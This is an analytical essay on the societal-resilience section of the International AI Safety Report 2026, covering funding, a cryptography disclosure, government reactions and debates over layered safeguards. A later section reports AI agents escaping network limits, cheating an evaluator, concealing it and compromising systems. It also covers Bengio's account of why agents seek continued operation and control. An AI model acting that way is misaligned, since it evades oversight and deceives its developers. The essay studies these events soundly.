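After a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix and every user has to install it, while an attacker needs only one user who hasn't. Faster discovery could therefore hurt defenders if repairs do not speed up too. Removing whole classes of flaw is a more lasting approach. The US defence research agency DARPA, for example, funds a project to translate old C code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors.

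The Report cites RAND's *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025) for the view that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. IFP predicts that the response to an attack in the near future would look much like the response to COVID-19, with lockdowns while each population waited for vaccines or treatments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees that attack and defence are asymmetric in biology but thinks technology could conceivably shift the balance, according to *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, a forum post that quotes him.

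Some defences are much less useful to attackers than others. Cleaner indoor air, for example, protects people from a virus but has no obvious use in making one. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes another possible example, a Google DeepMind method for watermarking AI-designed proteins so that DNA suppliers can recognise them. The method is a proof of concept, and an attacker could presumably avoid it by using a design tool that adds no watermark.

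Defences can also harm the society they protect. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI systems that help a government analyse vast amounts of data could also be used for surveillance and social control.

### Who pays

Bengio and colleagues expect private actors to underinvest in resilience because its benefits are spread widely. A hospital that cleans its air, for example, also protects its patients' families and colleagues, who pay nothing towards the filters. AI developers also bear only part of the cost when their systems cause harm. The Report lists possible remedies without choosing among them. Governments could offer tax credits, promise to buy a vaccine that does not exist yet, or use liability and insurance to make those who create risks pay more of the cost.

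The funding amounts in the Report are mostly small. The UK's AI Security Institute offered grants of up to £200,000 each, £4 million in total. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund in 2024. Anthropic announced $10 million for research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact, and OpenAI committed $50 million to causes such as AI literacy and community projects. These total roughly $67 million. Private investment in generative AI in 2024 was $33.9 billion, about 500 times as much, and the backers of OpenAI's Stargate project have pledged $500 billion for infrastructure over four years.

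But the Report also mentions a $25 billion pledge from the OpenAI Foundation, which would be almost three-quarters of that year's generative AI investment. Section 3.5's summary refers only to industry-linked commitments "in the tens of millions of dollars", which makes sense only if the pledge is left out. Leaving it out is reasonable, because the Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) reported that the money was for health research as well as AI resilience, and that the foundation had not said how quickly it would pay. But Bengio and colleagues should have explained the difference, because the summary and the full section leave readers with very different totals.

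Actual spending has grown since, though it remains far below the pledge. The foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, while its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (Beaty, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the foundation promised $1 billion in grants within a year across all its programmes. Zaremba later said the AI resilience grants it was finalising came to more than $130 million, about 0.5% of the $25 billion.

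Even that figure includes work outside the Report's definition of societal resilience, since one of the programme's four areas is the safety of AI models themselves. The $50 million that the Report counts from OpenAI has a similar problem. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces a second $50 million fund of the same kind, which supports community services, local journalism and the arts. Strong local institutions may well help in a crisis, but counting the whole sum as protection against AI would be hard to justify.

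OpenAI made the largest commitment of 2026 specifically for cyberdefence. In September it promised $1 billion to help protect essential services, starting in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). One of its agents had breached the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July. The News International's *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefense as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026) describes the $1 billion as subsidised access to OpenAI's security tools, so the amount depends on the price OpenAI sets for them. A water company may benefit a great deal from these tools, but it can't spend the subsidy on equipment or staff.

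### A test from cryptography

*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced on 5 December that the two companies' unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The announcement was an unplanned test of how fast society can adapt, but it came a year after the Report's evidence ends, so the Report does not discuss it. The companies had told the US government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. They stated that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect newer US standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

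On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

This was a quick start, but conditions were unusually favourable. The companies that found the weaknesses chose to warn the government and keep the details secret. Replacement standards were ready because cryptographers had spent years preparing for a different threat, whereas a health service facing a new pathogen will rarely have a vaccine ready.

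Finishing the switch will also be harder than starting it. Anthropic and OpenAI have skilled engineers and knew about the problem before almost anyone else, yet they may need nearly seven months to finish. Hospitals and water companies with old equipment will probably take longer. Open-weight models have recently trailed released closed models by about three to seven months in general ability. The models that found these weaknesses are still unreleased, which gives defenders some extra time, but open-weight models could still catch up before a slow switch is complete.

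Organisations may have to adopt further standards after the new ones. On 30 November, Anthropic published an AI-discovered quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems, which come from the same branch of mathematics as the main new standards. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded that the algorithm does not break those standards and advised organisations to continue the switch. The group does, however, expect the attack to improve.

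## How governments, researchers and the Report's own chair responded

The United States commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to support the final version, as Bengio confirmed when it was released. The Department of Commerce, which the 2025 edition had listed, did not reply when a journalist asked about the decision, and no official explanation appears to have followed.

The decision fits a change in American policy that began a year earlier. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in a Paris speech in February 2025 and said the way to win in AI was to build. A month later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of members. But the United States also left the Paris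 climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, so it may have objected to international undertakings in general rather than to anything in the text.

Resilience is an unlikely reason, because the same government adopted its new DNA screening policy in November 2026, and such screening is one of the main examples in section 3.5.

The practical loss is modest, because the writers did not need American approval and the companies they assessed still reviewed the draft. But the nominees on the Report's advisory panel are supposed to promote its findings in their own countries, and the United States, which has most of the leading AI developers, now has nobody in that role.

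### How officials and the press read it

Officials elsewhere were friendlier. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) reports that Bengio discussed the Report on 20 February 2026 with Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, the scholar Alondra Nelson and Adam Beaumont, director of the UK's AI Security Institute. Asked what had changed since the first edition, Bengio pointed to AI agents that can work for long periods, use credentials and the internet, and interact with one another while people see less of what they do. A few months later, agents of this kind caused the year's most discussed AI incident.

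Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* (2026) and China Daily both correctly reported that the Report makes no specific policy recommendations. China Daily also highlighted the passages on China's safety framework and on voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies.

Other coverage wrongly described the Report as recommending that developers and governments combine several safety measures. The mistake is easy to make because the Report explains what each measure does and presents layers as stronger protection, which reads much like advice. The Report is also often described as "backed" by governments, but a government does not endorse the findings by nominating an adviser.

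These slips matter more for resilience than for content filters. Bengio and his colleagues said that efforts such as media literacy lessons are largely untested, but a reader who hears that 29 governments are calling for these lessons will probably assume there is evidence that they work against AI-generated fakes.

### Singapore makes resilience a fourth pillar

Of the responses, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) adopted the Report's scheme most thoroughly. It sets out a research agenda that more than 100 people from 13 countries discussed in May 2026. The 2025 version sorted research into risk assessment, development and control, and included some resilience research in the control category. The 2026 version makes societal resilience "a distinct fourth pillar", on the grounds that growing misuse and malfunctions have shown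 that prevention alone is not enough.

The new part adopts the Report's four functions (resist, absorb, recover and adapt) and adds "identify" before them. Much of the new material concerns identification. For example, Casper and Mindermann want tools that trace a harmful open-weight model to its origin, and measures of how much developers rely on their own unreleased models to build and oversee the next ones.

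They also want infrastructure for AI agents. An agent could have an identity credential, so that a company it has harmed can find out who is responsible for it, and a reputation that carries over between transactions. Work on credentials is the most advanced, while methods for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour by agents are less mature. Some popular agent systems already ignore the files in which websites state what automated visitors may read.

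This use of "resilience" is broader than the Report's. Checking what a developer does with an unreleased model is closer to supervising the developer than to helping a hospital or a power company withstand a shock. The broader meaning lets the agenda cover more, but it makes it harder to tell how much anyone is doing to prepare organisations like hospitals for shocks.

Casper and Mindermann propose learning from today's smaller harms, because resilience improves with practice and large shocks offer few chances to practise. Section 3.5 could have used this argument. Their example is cybersecurity after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with much stronger hacking abilities than its predecessors. They report that new models increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. They expect similar abilities to spread within months, partly through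 open-weight models. Organisations that learn now to install security patches quickly will be better prepared for the next generation of models.

The argument is strongest where later shocks resemble earlier ones. A company that has learned to patch its servers in a day can do so again, whatever the flaw, but it is less clear that this experience would help it in a pandemic.

Singapore's adoption does not independently confirm the Report's position, because Bengio sat on the steering committee, Casper also wrote for the Report, and Stephen Clare, one of the Report's two lead writers, contributed. But the participants also included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, an unusually wide group to agree on a list of priorities. They agreed only on research topics, because policy was outside the agenda's scope. Casper and Mindermann also write that it is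 unclear whether existing institutions will adapt quickly enough.

### The case for putting resilience first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who worked on the 2026 edition, think resilience should be the main strategy. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but the improvement makes little difference until hospitals, courts and factories redesign their work, which they do slowly. If this is right, societies have time to adapt, and drastic measures to control AI development could do more harm than good.

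Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, with the people and organisations that can see the context. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether it came from a marketer or a fraudster. An email provider that sees the same message go to 10,000 strangers can judge this much better, and so can a bank that sees the payments.

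They also oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that restrict who can build or obtain powerful models. Like Bernardi and colleagues, they argue that such limits get harder to enforce as computing becomes cheaper. They add that the limits would concentrate AI in a few companies, so a flaw in one model could affect everyone who depends on it. The Report raises the same concern about single points of failure.

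The disagreement is clearest over open-weight models. Someone who counts layers of defence would say these models have lost most of those layers, while Narayanan and Kapoor see them as tools that defenders can also use and that make society less dependent on a few suppliers.

The two approaches share many measures, including incident reporting and support for defenders who adopt AI. But Bengio and his colleagues describe resilience as an outer layer for harms that other safeguards miss, while Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on it. The weak evidence for many resilience measures is therefore a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor.

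Their forecast of slow change is hard to test so far. Casper and Mindermann report that revenue from frontier models grew by more than 400% in a year, but they also cite an estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. Both figures are compatible with fast adoption by some customers and slow change almost everywhere else. Slow adoption is less reassuring about misuse than about jobs, because a single capable group can carry out a cyberattack, while many firms have to reorganise before AI transforms the labour market.

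Neither Narayanan nor Kapoor appears to have published a detailed assessment of section 3.5, and others have published little criticism of it. Readers may agree with the section, or it may have attracted little attention because it is short and near the end of a long report.

### When the AI itself causes the harm

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around limits on their network access and communicated across runs that should have stayed separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on the incident by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs.

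In February, Bengio and his colleagues had judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. The incident does not strictly contradict this, because the Report's definition requires that nobody has a clear path to regaining control, and people did stop the agents. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, defines loss of control more broadly, as humans being unable to *reliably* direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The incident comes much closer to meeting that definition.

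Still, the February judgement is less reassuring than it was. Bengio had already said at the launch that several concerns "were only theoretical until this year" (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). He now saw three conditions met together in a real system outside the laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew the immediate lesson that basic cybersecurity practices were missing and that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. The lesson it considers more serious is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do, and that nobody knows whether today's safeguards will hold once agents can understand them and plan around them. "The traditional model of safeguarding", the panel concluded,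 "is unravelling". In its preliminary report in July, quoted by Rudaw, the panel had stated that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions.

The panel did not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and it made no recommendations. It did endorse "defence in depth" in its brief, because neither alignment (training a system to pursue the goals its developers intend) nor technical controls are known to work perfectly. Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, pointed to the layered safeguards used in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity as a starting point, but warned that they may not be enough for more capable agents.

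Bengio went further under his own name, calling the recent incidents "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI" in *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026). Two days later, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he offered hypotheses about the cause. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, which is full of people pursuing goals. They then train it by trial and error, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The finished system acts as if it were still seeking those rewards, and almost any goal is easier to reach if the system stays in operation and gains control over its surroundings. A more capable system is also better at finding ways to reach its goals, including ways its developers did not foresee.

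If that account is correct, a better sandbox can limit the misbehaviour but does not remove its cause. Bengio expects the misbehaviour to become more severe as capabilities grow, unless developers change the principles they use to train their most advanced models.

His policy proposals follow from this. In a Korea Times interview, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he called for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. A week later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he argued that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe before they train it, and again before they deploy it. He also asked for licences, liability insurance, incident reporting and AI that is "safe by design". These were his own proposals, since the Report makes none. The short speech was almost entirely about prevention and did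 not mention societal resilience, although the Report he chairs had just given resilience its own section.

Bengio also has a stake in the argument about training, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build trustworthy AI by other methods, with CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. He calls his proposed system Scientist AI, and it would have no goals of its own. He proposes using it as a guardrail, among other things. It would estimate the probability that another agent's planned action breaks a safety rule, and block the action if the risk is too high. The guardrail would be another layer of protection, so even Bengio's alternative is compatible with defence in depth. He wants at least one layer whose good behaviour does not depend on the training methods he distrusts.

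### The objection that companies are to blame

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject the panel's framing in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the agents did what their developer, OpenAI, had built them to do. In their account, OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few limits, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They also warn against reading an agent's written reasoning as evidence of motives, because a model produces whatever text is plausible given its training and input. They would rather hold companies liable than treat the incident as a technical mystery.

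The dispute is narrower than it looks, because the panel itself named neglected security as the immediate lesson and Bengio wrote that his wording was not meant to absolve developers. Casper and Mindermann had reported in July that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that market incentives had not been enough to make companies use them. Developers have to predict what an agent will do next whether or not it has anything like a motive.

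The harder disagreement is about the remedy. Liability, one of the measures in section 3.5, gives companies a reason to take care. But the panel noted, in passages that Tucker and colleagues quote, that courts would have to settle difficult questions about causation and reasonable care, and that some losses could be too large for any single firm to pay. Liability gives a company less reason to prevent a catastrophe it could not pay for, and compensation is of little use if nobody can stop the system that caused the harm.

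### Who the attacker is, and how fast society can adapt

Much of the disagreement over layers depends on whether the adversary is a person or the AI. A person who wants to make a weapon needs materials, money and time, and may fear arrest. Each gives defenders outside the AI system a chance to interfere. A misaligned AI may already be inside several of the layers. According to Casper and Mindermann, developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, even in safety evaluations, which may make the oversight itself hard for people to verify. If the overseer and the agent share a flaw, both layers can fail at once.

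This problem affects the outermost layers less. A DNA supplier's customer checks do not depend on an AI agent obeying anyone, and a hospital can restore its records from an offline copy no matter who destroyed the originals. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue in their essay that well-protected infrastructure would limit the damage from a misaligned system. They regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss. In the 2026 incident, agents pursued unwanted goals outside the laboratory, which weakens that judgement somewhat. But the panel also found that ordinary security was lacking, which supports the essay's emphasis on it.

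More spending cannot remove the limits of resilience in a loss of control over AI. Recovery depends on the shock ending and on people still running the institutions that rebuild. After a loss of control, as the Report defines it, there is no clear way to restore those conditions. Outer defences might prevent a misaligned system from getting that far, but stockpiles and insurance schemes could do little afterwards.

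The other disagreement is about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change over decades, while Casper and Mindermann write that a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible "within months or years". Open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months, but the American rules on DNA screening will have taken years to come into force. If capabilities keep spreading this quickly, a society that begins to adapt only when a danger is obvious will often finish too late.

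Supporters of layered safeguards can accept most of this and still defend the approach. An imperfect safeguard stops some attacks and delays others, and a prepared society suffers less from those that succeed. People halted the agents in the OpenAI incident before the damage spread further. The panel is right that this success is no assurance about later systems, but it gave developers a detailed record of how their safeguards had failed and a chance to repair them before more capable agents arrived.
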